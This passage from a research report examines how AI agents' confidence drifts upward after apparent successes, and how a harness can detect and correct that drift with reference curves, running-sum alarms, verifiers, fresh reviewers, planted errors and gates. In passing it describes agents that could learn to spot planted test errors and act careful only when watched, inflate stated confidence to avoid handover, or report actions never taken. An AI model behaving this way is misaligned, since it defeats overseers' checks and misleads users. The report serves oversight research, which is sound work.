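The same researchers had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and passed them despite a defect in the other two. One of these undetected defects was in a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

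Visible failures seem to have made people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single apparent success may therefore undo the effect of a failure. But the 11 cases come from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues describe the result as suggestive.

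Another result from the experiment counts against a steady decline in care. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. They had seen their first three results by then, so they knew that work could pass the supplied checks and still be wrong. Practice may also have helped. In both halves, about 92% of attempts at tasks with a silent defect included at least one check beyond the compulsory one, so people didn't check more often in the second half, but they chose better checks and understood the results better.

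Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had checked well enough. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect remained, the participant rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 people who corrected faulty plans for a team of AI agents did less checking as a session went on. Early in a session, participants often recalculated numbers or inspected intermediate results. In the second half, they more often accepted anything that looked plausible. Meanwhile, their average trust rose from 3.6 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale.

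The apparent complacency is uncertain because the two trust scores measure different things. Before the session, participants rated how much they trusted information from language models in general. Afterwards, they rated how much they had trusted two particular editing tools. The researchers attribute the decline in checking to fatigue, which is plausible for sessions that lasted up to 171 minutes. They also gave participants plans that contained errors, so the participants hardly had a run of success.

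User complacency matters for agents because the same successes may make both the user and the agent less careful. Suppose the coding agent with the login patch has already fixed ten bugs for the same maintainer. If that record leads the agent to skip the full test suite and the maintainer to skim the patch, neither will catch the broken password reset. None of these studies measured an agent and its user together, so this possibility is untested.

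### Predictions for agents

The roulette experiment would be the easiest to repeat with an agent. The agent would guess the output of a random-number tool, knowing that the odds are even, and state its confidence before each guess. The correct confidence is always 50%, so any rise after a run of correct guesses would be bias. A second copy of the agent could be shown the same guesses labelled as another model's, to test whether the effect depends on whose successes they are. Models are trained on text about the hot-hand fallacy and may recognise the puzzle, so a good version would hide the random process inside an ordinary-looking task.

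The study of managers suggests that an agent will pay less attention to outside evidence after a run of successes. To test this, a researcher could give one of two copies of a coding agent a record of passed tests on unrelated work, then show both copies the same patch and the same reviewer's objection. If the copy with the record lost less confidence in the patch than the other copy did, success would have made it harder to correct. The tests need to be on unrelated work because passed tests on the patch itself would be a good reason to doubt the reviewer.

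We might predict from the anagram game that an agent will become more confident after any pass, even a narrow one. But an agent that passed the login test on its ninth attempt should usually be less sure of the rest of the task than one that passed on its first. Researchers could check whether the agent's stated confidence reflects the eight failures or only the final pass.

The coding experiment suggests that an agent will test its work more carefully right after a visible failure and return to its old habits after one success. People may do this because they stop thinking about the failure. An agent still has the failure in its context, word for word, unless the harness has summarised it. If the agent became less careful just as quickly with the failure still in its context, forgetting couldn't be the reason.

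Some explanations for human behaviour may not apply to agents. A model's weights don't change during an episode, so it can't tire as a person does after two hours of checking, although a long context can lower its accuracy. Psychologists often use self-esteem or mood to explain people's tendency to credit themselves for success, and neither has an established equivalent in a language model. An agent also has no career, so a secure reputation can't explain its bold forecasts.

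Agents could still show the same behaviour for other reasons. Models learn from text in which people talk about being on a winning streak, and their training may reward confident reports. We can therefore draw hypotheses about agents from the human studies, but we can't use them to predict how large an effect to expect.

People also remember their successes from day to day, while an agent usually starts each episode with no memory of its own. The closest match to an analyst after four good quarters would be an agent whose harness stores notes on past successes and loads them into each new task.

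## How a harness could detect the drift

To detect drift, a harness needs either past episodes with known results or a second assessment of the work in progress, such as a rating from another copy of the model. It can't measure calibration in a running episode, because the episode has no outcome yet. Even a finished episode reveals little by itself, since a calibrated agent should still fail one in ten of the episodes it gives a 90% chance of success.

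### The reference curve

The reference curve shows what share of past episodes succeeded after passing a given number of subgoals. To build it, the harness needs a list of events that it can recognise without the agent's help, such as a test command that finishes without an error. Each time such an event occurs, the harness adds one to the episode's count of passed subgoals and records the agent's stated confidence that it will finish the task. It records the outcome once hidden tests or the maintainer determine whether the task succeeded. For each count, the harness then takes every episode that got that far and subtracts the share that succeeded from the mean confidence recorded at that count.

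Suppose a coding agent has attempted 400 bug fixes, each with three subgoals, and that no fix succeeds unless it passes all three. With invented numbers, the log might look like this:

| Subgoals passed | Episodes that got this far | Final successes | Reference curve | Mean stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 160 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 320 | 160 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
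| 2 | 250 | 160 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 200 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

Mean confidence rises by 50 points between the first row and the last. The reference curve rises by 40, so 40 points of the increase were justified and the other 10 are upward drift.

The harness can detect the drift without determining whether a passed subgoal was sound. For the earlier agent that treats weak checks as reliable, the reference curve would be at 0.55 after nine passes, well below the agent's confidence of 0.90.

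The main difficulty is collecting enough data. If half of the episodes at some point on the curve succeed, the standard error of that share is √(0.25/n), which is 5 percentage points for 100 episodes. Each point on the curve therefore needs about 100 episodes for a gap of 10 percentage points to exceed two standard errors, and about 200 for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. Fewer episodes reach the later counts, so getting 100 episodes at the third subgoal would take 200 attempts in this example. Testing whether the gap has grown is harder, because the same episodes appear in several rows. The simplest solution is to resample whole episodes many times, rebuild the table each time and see how often the growth disappears.

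A reference curve applies to one agent and one mix of tasks, so it may be wrong after a model update or a move to harder tasks. The harness can also bias its own data by handing over every episode in which the agent looks too confident. The harness can't record how those episodes would have ended without the handover, and the remaining ones make the agent look better calibrated than it is. Letting a random share of low-risk episodes run to the end regardless would avoid this.

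During a live episode, the harness can compare the agent's stated confidence with the curve of past success rates. If the agent states 95% confidence after two passes, and past episodes at that point succeeded 64% of the time, the difference is 31 percentage points. The agent might still be right, because this bug could be easier than most, so the difference is a reason to look closer rather than a measurement of error.

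Research on conversations shows why calibration error should be calculated separately at each point. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) computed expected calibration error for each turn, using the probability a model gave to its own wording as its confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, the error was 6.4% for first answers and 26.4% after a user had tried to talk the model out of its answer. Pooling all the turns gave 9.4%, which hides most of the increase. The researchers also trained a small network to read confidence from the model's internal activity, which kept the error below 10% at every turn.

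### A running-sum alarm

A reference curve shows drift only after a batch of episodes, but a running sum can be updated as each outcome arrives. For the nth finished episode, let c be the confidence the agent stated and y the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The sum starts at zero and follows

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + cₙ − yₙ − K).

The harness raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. If the agent is calibrated, c − y averages zero, and the allowance K pulls the sum back down. If the agent is overconfident by more than K on average, the sum climbs. Engineers call this a CUSUM chart and have used it in factories since the 1950s. They usually set K to half the smallest shift they want to catch quickly, so 0.05 would suit a 10-point gap.

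If the agent always states a 0.70 chance of success and K is 0.05, each failure adds 0.65 to the sum and each success subtracts 0.35. By a standard approximation, a threshold of 5 gives a false alarm about once every 400 episodes if the agent does succeed 70% of the time. If its success rate drops to 60%, the alarm comes after about 70 episodes. A threshold of 3 would halve that delay to about 35 episodes but increase false alarms to about one every 110 episodes.

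This alarm detects overconfidence of any kind, so to detect drift, the harness could keep two sums, one for the confidence stated before the first subgoal and one for the confidence stated after the third. If only the later sum sets off its alarm, the agent's overconfidence has probably grown during the episodes. If both sums do, the agent may have been overconfident from the start.

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) develops a version that handles varying confidence better. For each outcome, it takes the probability of that outcome if the true odds were, for example, half the stated odds, divides it by the probability at the stated odds, and adds the logarithm of the result. A confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and half of that is 4.5 to 1, or 0.82. A failure then adds ln(0.18/0.10), or 0.60, and a success subtracts 0.10. To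 set the threshold, the researchers repeatedly simulate the outcomes that calibrated predictions would produce, so the threshold adjusts to the confidence levels that occur.

In simulations, they allowed about one false alarm per 200 predictions. When the true odds fell to half the predicted odds, the alarm came after 38 predictions on average. They also applied the chart to a program that sorts photographs of animals and vehicles, but not to agents. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this type of monitoring for deployed language models but warns that successive observations may depend on one another. A coding agent that fixes ten bugs in one badly tested repository might fail several times for the same reason, and the sum would rise faster than the simulations assume.

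Detector settings that work for one model may fail for another. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), running-sum detectors tuned on GPT-4o-mini caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule caught 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 dialogues where nothing had changed. These tests covered changes within a dialogue, not overconfidence across episodes, but developers should still expect to retune a harness's alarm for each model.

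### Testing an episode while it runs

Many harnesses use a verifier, a model that scores an agent's work after each step. If the harness stops the agent whenever the score falls below some limit, the risk of stopping a good episode by mistake grows with the number of checks. With a 5% chance of such a mistake at each check, and independent errors, 20 checks would stop 64% of good episodes. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) raises the same concern about repeated checks and sets the limits for all the checks together.

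Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, built a sequential test for this purpose, a test that stays valid however often the harness looks. It compares how likely the verifier's scores so far would be in a failing episode and in a successful one. The ratio is

M = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π),

where π is the agent's overall success rate and g is the estimated chance of success given the scores so far. A simple classifier, trained on past episodes, supplies g. If π is 0.6 and g has fallen to 0.2, M is 4 × 1.5, or 6, so these scores are six times as likely in a failing episode.

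If the harness knew this ratio exactly, it could keep false alarms below 10% by raising an alarm only when M reached 10. Because the harness has to estimate the ratio, Sadhuka and colleagues set the limit from data. They record the highest M in each past successful episode and choose a limit that very few of those episodes crossed. The false-alarm rate then applies to the whole episode, not to each check. For a 10% rate, their settings require at least 49 successful episodes, and a few hundred episodes, successful or not, worked well in practice.

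They tested the method on six sets of questions with two tool-using agents and one reasoning model. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, they allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 40%. Stopping on the raw verifier score caught 84% of failing runs but also flagged 60% of successful ones. The sequential test caught 78% of failing runs and flagged 31% of successful ones. Calibrating the verifier's scores by rescaling them did not keep false alarms within the limit, so good calibration at each step isn't enough for a harness that checks repeatedly.

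An alarm of this kind means that the episode is probably failing, not that the agent is overconfident. To detect overconfidence, the harness would have to combine the alarm with the agent's stated confidence, and treat an episode as suspect if the alarm sounds while the agent still puts its chance of success at 90%. If failing and successful episodes get the same scores, as they will when the verifier relies on the same weak checks as the agent, no test based on those scores can do better than guessing. Early alarms may also be unreliable on research tasks, where Li and colleagues found that mid-run signals predict the outcome poorly.

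*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes an alarm that doesn't need labelled failures. It learns what healthy runs look like and keeps running sums of how surprising each new step is. This should help detect agents that loop or get stuck, but it seems less suited to drift, because an overconfident agent may go on producing steps that look ordinary.

### Asking a fresh instance

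A harness can compare the agent's confidence with that of a fresh instance of the same model. After each passed subgoal, it would show the fresh instance the task, the current patch and the test results, but not the agent's reasoning, and ask how likely the task is to succeed. It would then subtract this estimate from the agent's own. Self-attribution bias should make the agent's estimate higher, and if the difference grew as more subgoals appeared to succeed, drift would be a likely cause.

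A growing difference could also mean that the fresh instance's estimates have become too pessimistic. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, fresh estimators gave more pessimistic estimates as runs went on, whether or not the runs later succeeded. To check this, the harness would need a reference curve and a gap for both raters.

The evidence that a fresh instance finds more errors is mixed. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. The same model then reviewed them. A fresh session found 27% of the errors, and a single review in the original session found 28%. The fresh session raised fewer false alarms, but its overall lead could be due to chance. It clearly beat a second review in the original session. Song first reported a clear advantage over the single review too, but it disappeared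 once one run with unverifiable records was excluded.

These results may not contradict the much larger benefit that Khullar and colleagues found. Khullar's models rated whether a patch worked, while Song's had to locate particular errors, many of which no reviewer found. A harness that collects confidence ratings is closer to Khullar's setup.

Using another model might help more. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) added GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models as reviewers of the same 30 pieces. Together, one fresh review by Claude and one by another model found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The weakest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing itself.

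Reviewers can also reject too many correct answers. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models that reviewed their own answers caught more errors than any other reviewer tested, but they also rejected 35% of the answers that were right. A low rating from such a reviewer would give the harness very weak evidence of an error.

All three experiments used finished work. A harness could repeat the comparison after every subgoal of a live episode and track how the difference changes, but this is a proposal that these experiments did not test.

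### Counting checks

A harness can also track how often the agent checks its work. It would divide the number of checks by the number of actions that could do damage, such as editing a file, deleting a record or sending a message. If the coding agent ran three tests for its first four edits and one test for its next nine, the ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.11. The harness should compare these ratios with the same agent's usual ratio at the same stage of similar tasks.

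Using this ratio to measure drift is also only a proposal, but similar counts have helped to predict failure. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) forecast the results of unfinished runs from several hundred features, including the number of edits per test and whether the agent submitted without testing. The forecasts relied mostly on such signs in the agent's behaviour and text, and less on comparisons with a known correct solution. The paper doesn't report how well the testing ratio predicts failure on its own.

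A steady ratio doesn't rule out drift. The agents in FEATUREARC kept testing their work, but their tests often missed the faults. A harness should therefore count the checks and also measure how well they catch faults.

### Planting harmless errors

A harness could plant known errors and check whether the agent notices them. For example, it could alter a summary of the login patch so that it mentions the wrong file, or give a test result that contradicts the log above it. It would plant these errors at random points and compare the share the agent caught after zero, one, two or more passed subgoals. A falling share would be direct evidence that the agent was becoming less careful.

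The planted error has to be harmless, which is hard to ensure. When Serval raised one number in a model's own ledger, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. It would be safer to copy the episode, plant the error in the copy, run the copy for a few steps in an isolated environment and then delete it. The real episode would continue without the error, but the harness would have to run the extra steps.

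The method also needs many trials. If an agent normally notices half of the planted errors, an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 35% would require about 170 trials at each stage. Errors as difficult as Song's, of which reviewers found little more than a quarter, would leave less room for a decline to show. Errors that are too easy would also hide a decline, because even a careless agent would catch them.

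Song's experiments show that planted errors can measure how well a model reviews finished work. Using them to measure whether an agent becomes less careful during a task is still a proposal. An agent might also learn to recognise the planted errors, perhaps because they are cruder than its own mistakes, and then appear careful only where the harness is testing it.

### Predictors that learn from past runs

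A learned predictor can use much more of the record than a reference curve, which uses only the number of subgoals passed. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, a method from Zhang and colleagues at Salesforce, computes 48 features from the probabilities that the model assigned to the words it wrote, such as how these changed from step to step, how much they varied within a step, and how high they were at the first and last steps. A logistic regression trained on a few hundred runs combines the features into one probability of success.

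On Humanity's Last Exam, the expected calibration error was 0.656 for the agents' stated confidence and 0.031 for the predictor. AUROC improved much less, from 0.614 to 0.644. So most of the gain came from learning that the agents usually fail on these questions, and little came from distinguishing successful runs from failed ones. On GPQA, both measures improved, with calibration error falling from 0.454 to 0.102 and AUROC rising from 0.593 to 0.706.

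The predictor in these experiments takes a finished run as input, so it could correct an agent's final report but hasn't been shown to detect drift during the run. It also needs word probabilities, which some commercial models don't expose.

Another approach is to train the agent itself to state its confidence more accurately. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* does this with the small model in the household game. The model's reward for each stated confidence c was 1 − (c − y)², where y is 1 if that attempt finally succeeded and 0 if it failed. This reward is highest on average when the agent states its true chance of success. If the chance is 0.3, stating 0.3 earns 0.79 on average and stating 0.9 earns 0.43.

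Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. But mean confidence fell to between 0.08 and 0.16, much closer to the 6% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. Much of the improvement therefore came from lower confidence overall, and reporting the same low number at every step would have achieved that too.

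The rest of the gain came mostly from recognising hard tasks. Training raised the AUROC of the confidence stated at the first step from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. It did not clearly improve the ranking of attempts at the *same* task. This is a serious limit for detecting drift, because the harness has to detect whether a particular attempt has gone wrong after a good start. In a second text game, training did improve this ranking, but only over the first few steps.

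On some kinds of task, a run's outcome can be partly predicted before the run ends. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a predictor that stops a run once it gives one outcome a probability of at least 90%. On two benchmarks of tool use, it stopped 45% and 37% of runs early, and its predictions for those runs were correct 84% and 90% of the time, respectively. It was overconfident on the first benchmark, where its accuracy should have been at least 90%. On a third benchmark, of simulated medical consultations, its accuracy was close to chance.

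### Signs inside the model

A harness with access to a model's internal activity could look for signs of trouble before they appear in the agent's behaviour. In *Doomed from the Start*, simple classifiers that read this activity after the first round matched or beat the best result that a monitor of visible behaviour reached two or three rounds later.

It would be especially useful to detect when an agent has settled on an answer too early. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 research questions and measured how similar its internal activity was across the ten runs at the fourth step. On questions where the activity was more similar, the runs tended to vary less in length (a correlation of −0.35). Much of this was because the runs had found the same documents.

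Similar activity didn't mean that the agent was right. Average similarity was 0.90 for questions that it usually answered correctly and 0.93 for those on which it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that could be due to chance. A monitor that used three partial runs per question reached an AUROC of 0.81 for predicting whether the runs would vary, not whether they would succeed. Classifiers that Mehta and Datta trained to predict success from the internal activity of single runs performed near or below chance.

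This method can show that an agent has settled on an answer, but not that it did so too soon. A harness could use it to choose which episodes to examine more closely, but would need a separate check, such as a test or a reviewer, to find out whether the answer was wrong.

### Moving a predictor to a new agent

Developers replace models often, so a predictor trained on one agent will soon have to work on another. Shi and colleagues tested this by training EarlyEval on all but one of the agents in their data and applying it to the one left out. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped about 35% of runs early, and its predictions were correct for about 95% of those. Its errors changed each agent's measured success rate by 1.1 percentage points on average.

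A predictor can be accurate on average but much less accurate for one agent. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tested a predictor of the same design on 4,989 runs by ten models. When the predictor stopped a run and forecast success, its average confidence was 96.6% and it was right 94.7% of the time. For GPT-5 mini, however, only 78% of 235 such forecasts were right. Overall, the predictor's forecasts of failure were worse than its forecasts of success, with an average confidence of 96% and an accuracy of 85%.

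Cao then checked whether these errors were a general problem. When one predictor judged a pair of unfamiliar agents, its calibration errors for the two typically differed by 1.8 percentage points for forecasts of success and 3.9 for forecasts of failure. Both differences were below the 5-point threshold Cao had set in advance for a general problem. But two errors remained after every check, including a correction for how often each agent succeeds. The predictor was overconfident by about 14 points when it forecast success for GPT-5 mini and by about 11 when it forecast failure for Claude Opus 4.6.

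Cao couldn't confirm either error on TerminalBench. The predictor never forecast success for GPT-5 mini there, so that error could not occur, and the error for Claude Opus 4.6 didn't meet the criterion. The two errors may therefore depend on the benchmark as much as on the agent.

Moving a calibrator to new tasks can reduce its accuracy more than moving it to a new agent. Zhang and colleagues trained a calibrator on one set of exam questions, MMLU-Pro, and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam. Its calibration error was 0.504, compared with 0.031 for a calibrator trained on Humanity's Last Exam itself. Training on a wider mix of questions helped. A calibrator trained on seven sets had an error of 0.118 on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants, slightly better than the 0.142 of one trained on GAIA itself. But it was worse at ranking the runs, with an AUROC of 0.647 against 0.686.

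A harness can therefore start with a borrowed predictor, but it should check the predictor's forecasts against the new agent's results before acting on them. The running-sum alarm can also do this check, using the predictor's probability in place of the agent's confidence.

### Whether asking changes the agent

Several of these methods depend on repeatedly asking the agent for its confidence. Theron's experiment with confidence tags suggests that writing "95%" might make an agent check less afterward, so the measurement could cause some of the carelessness the harness is meant to detect.

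*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* reports that an agent's success rate was 20.1% before training and 18.8% after training in which the only change to the reward was a bonus for stating confidence in the right format. This shows that training an agent to use the format does little harm. Because the untrained agent also had to state its confidence at every step, the comparison doesn't show whether asking for confidence is itself harmful.

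The harness can avoid most of the risk by asking a separate copy of the agent each time, which takes one extra model call per reading. A new copy also has no earlier estimates to repeat. Methods based on word probabilities or internal activity work without asking the agent anything.

Even with copying, if a low number triggers a handover and training rewards the agent for finishing tasks by itself, the agent could learn to state high numbers regardless of its chances of success. No experiment described here tests this. One precaution would be to keep the confidence readings from affecting the agent's reward, except to reward their accuracy.

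To measure how asking an agent how confident it is affects its behavior, a harness could randomly assign episodes to three groups: one where it asks nothing, one where it asks a copy of the agent, and one where it asks the agent in its own context. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 50% to 45% would require about 1,560 episodes per group. Comparing the number of checks per risky action might reveal a difference sooner, because each episode provides many observations instead of one.

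## What helps once drift or overconfidence is found

When a harness flags an agent as possibly overconfident, it can make the agent reconsider, restart the task, correct the stated confidence or check the work by other means. Researchers have tested all of these remedies, but only against overconfidence or task failure in general. None of the tests shows whether a remedy stops the overconfidence gap from growing as subgoals succeed.

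### Reflecting during the run or restarting after it

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that intervenes while the agent is working. At every step, the agent states its confidence and explains its doubts, and both stay in its context. If its confidence is below a threshold, usually between 0.8 and 0.95, the agent sets aside the action it proposed and drafts three alternatives that address its doubts. The harness adds up the confidence for each distinct action and picks the action with the highest total, so two drafts that propose the same action at 0.6 each beat a single draft of a different action at 0.9.

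The researchers tested the method on 140 tasks in the ALFWorld household simulation and 140 in WebShop, a simulated online shop:

| Method | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Records its doubts but never reflects | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Samples six actions per step and takes a majority vote | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Reflects when confidence is low but doesn't keep its doubts | 72.9% | 38.6% |
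| Records its doubts and reflects | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Recording doubts helped little by itself. Majority voting, which doesn't use stated confidence, produced more than half of the full method's gain, so much of the benefit may come from considering several actions.

In ALFWorld, the full method solved 20 tasks that the ordinary agent failed, but failed five that the ordinary agent solved. In one of those five, the agent correctly found a pen. Its reflection then suggested the pen might be a pencil, and it searched elsewhere until it ran out of steps.

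Reflection can also create overconfidence. Confidence often rose more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded, because the agent had convinced itself that a plausible but wrong plan was right. Zhang and colleagues call this "delusional confirmation". Confidence also tended to start high in successful runs, so it had less room to rise.

The threshold strongly affects how often the agent reflects. Raising it from 0.85 to 0.9 made the agent reflect on 77% of its steps instead of about 36%, and the agent solved six more tasks out of 140. At 0.95, it reflected on 83% of its steps and solved three fewer tasks than at 0.9.

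*BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets a web-research agent finish an attempt before intervening. If the agent's confidence in its answer is below a threshold, the harness starts a new attempt, up to ten in total. If no attempt reaches the threshold, it returns the most confident answer. The researchers set the threshold by running the agent on a separate set of questions and choosing the lowest confidence level above which its accuracy exceeded its overall average by a fixed proportion.

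Both models in the experiment were badly overconfident. When they stated 90% to 94% confidence, they were right at most 53% of the time. But they were almost never right when they stated less than 70%, so low confidence was still a good reason to reject an answer. A confidence threshold chosen from past results can work for a poorly calibrated agent if the agent usually gives correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

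The table shows the version that tells each new attempt which earlier answers to avoid:

| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Majority vote of ten | Restarts | Average attempts with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, BrowseComp | 33.8% | 47.5% | 54.5% | 3.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, BrowseComp-zh | 38.0% | 50.5% | 54.0% | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, BrowseComp | 29.5% | 36.7% | 41.8% | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, BrowseComp-zh | 51.1% | 59.9% | 54.3% | 3.7 |

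Restarts beat ten-way voting in three of the four cases, with far fewer attempts. In the fourth, DeepSeek did better when it restarted without information about earlier answers, reaching 59.2%. It is right about half the time on that benchmark, so the harness's instruction to avoid earlier answers may sometimes have ruled out a correct one.

Li and colleagues compared reflecting with restarting, using two models and three research benchmarks. The agent either reflected whenever its confidence fell below 0.8 or restarted when its final confidence was below 0.9. The researchers counted every step, including reflections and abandoned attempts. For similar numbers of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy with both models on all three benchmarks.

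This fits their earlier finding that confidence is a poor predictor of a research task's outcome until the last step. The result may not carry over to coding, where confidence halfway through was more informative. A coding agent also changes files, so the harness would have to restore them before a restart. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

Restarting could in principle remove upward drift as well, because the new attempt begins without a record of apparent successes. Nobody has tested this.

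### Confidence that is wrongly high

Both methods respond only to low confidence, so they can't catch an agent that is confident and wrong. Upward drift makes this worse. In the earlier example of ten subgoals, the agent that takes weak checks at face value is 81% confident after eight passes and 90% confident after nine. A threshold of 85% would make it reflect after each of the first eight passes but not after the ninth, when it is more overconfident and its true chance of success is 55%.

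A second model can monitor the run for signs of trouble without relying on the agent's own confidence. Li and colleagues had GLM-5.1 read unfinished BrowseComp runs by GLM-4.7 and look for problems such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through a run, this predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's confidence. At the end, the agent's confidence was the better predictor, at 0.93 against 0.81. This was a small demonstration with one pair of models on one benchmark.

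The harness could also correct the agent's confidence before comparing it with the threshold. Subtracting the average gap measured with the reference curve would make the estimates right on average. But it would lower the estimates for good and bad patches equally, so it wouldn't help identify which patches to examine.

### Asking a reviewer to find bugs

The same limit affects a remedy that Kaddour and colleagues tested on finished patches. They told the reviewer to look for problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before estimating the chance that the patch was correct. The "fall" columns show how much lower its estimates were than an ordinary reviewer's.

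| Model | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, bug-finding | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, bug-finding | Fall for good patches | Fall for bad patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 8 points | 16 points |

With a bug-finding review, the share of failed patches that reviewers rated at least 70% likely to succeed fell from 72% to 45%. The reviewers were still overconfident by 20 to 40 points on average. The review cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary one.

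One patch that failed was supposed to add a missing identifier to the search results of Open Library, an online book catalogue. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would drop the new field, and gave it 25%.

For GPT, though, the prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad patches by almost the same amount. Suppose a good patch and a bad one both start at 0.75, and the harness accepts anything above 0.65. GPT's average drops would lower them to 0.64 and 0.63, so the harness would reject both. Raising the threshold to 0.77 would have done the same without the longer review. Gemini's average drops would lower the good patch to 0.70 and the bad one to 0.57, so the harness would accept only the good one. Claude's estimates also fell more for bad patches than for good ones, but with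 only 100 tasks, the differences for both Gemini and Claude could be due to chance.

Simple recalibration worked better for GPT. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated confidence into an observed success rate. This cut the calibration error of GPT's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01. An error that small on 100 patches suggests they fitted and tested the curve on the same data, because the success rate in a new sample would usually differ by several points. GPT's estimates also barely separated good patches from bad ones, so the fitted curve must be nearly flat and give almost every patch about a 35% chance of success. That matches the average success rate but doesn't help a maintainer decide which patch to read first.

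Calibration and ranking can move in opposite directions. When the researchers took the lower of GPT's estimates from before and after the work, calibration error fell to 0.32 and AUROC, which measures ranking, was 0.57. Taking the higher estimate raised calibration error to 0.44 but also raised AUROC to 0.68. Claude's results showed the same pattern.

Recalibration is therefore enough if the harness only reports to users how often to expect failure. The harness needs new evidence about each patch to choose which ones require more work.

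### Checks that don't rely on the agent's opinion

A fixed rule in program code, such as a test runner, provides such evidence with the least computation. *VReAct* (2026) calls such a rule a gate and notes that its results are repeatable but not necessarily correct, because it misses any fault the rule doesn't describe. In *NOMOS* (2026), a gate that enforced an airline's policies took about three microseconds per decision. A language model doing the same job needed 347 calls over 250 simulated conversations, and task success didn't differ significantly between the two.

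Gates can also check an agent's final report. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a gate that checks whether an in-car assistant carried out every action it claims. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) describes one that lets an agent finish only when logged evidence supports every required claim. A gate like this could catch a customer-service agent that reports a refund it never made. It would catch the faulty login patch only if the required evidence included the full test suite, since the agent did run the one test it relied on.

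When no simple rule can check an agent's work, a model can do it. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2026) treats an agent's claim that it has finished as a proposal for a separate auditor to check. In one task, the agent had to enter the host cities of three conferences over seven years in a spreadsheet. The auditor rejected the agent's first claim because the spreadsheet had only 8 of the 21 cities, and accepted the work once all 21 were there.

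The researchers also compared two verifiers on 354 runs of desktop tasks. One could inspect files, command outputs and application settings, and the other saw only screenshots. The first accepted 81% of the successful runs, and the screenshot-only verifier accepted 67%. Judging from the published scores, more than a quarter of the runs each verifier accepted had failed. The extra evidence mainly made the verifier less likely to reject successful runs.

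The whole StructAgent framework raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate on these tasks from 31.6% to 62.2%. The framework also changes how the agent plans, remembers and uses tools, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the auditor. The researchers examined 83 failed runs and attributed 30% of them mainly to the verifier.

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) hides the agent's account of its work from the checker, which sees only the original task and the state of the computer. This should prevent self-attribution bias. In one task, the checker found that the agent had saved only 8 of 14 calendar events. However, the checker passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it, mostly because it couldn't work out the correct values itself. Only 29 of the 108 runs were completely right, so at least 70% of the results it passed contained an error.

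A checker like this could itself add to upward drift if the agent treats a pass as proof. A harness could reduce that risk by telling the agent exactly what the checker confirmed, for example "the file exists and contains 14 events", instead of "verified".

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small verifier called Scout on runs in which people had marked every wrong step. Scout scores several attempts at the same task, and the harness keeps the highest-scoring one.

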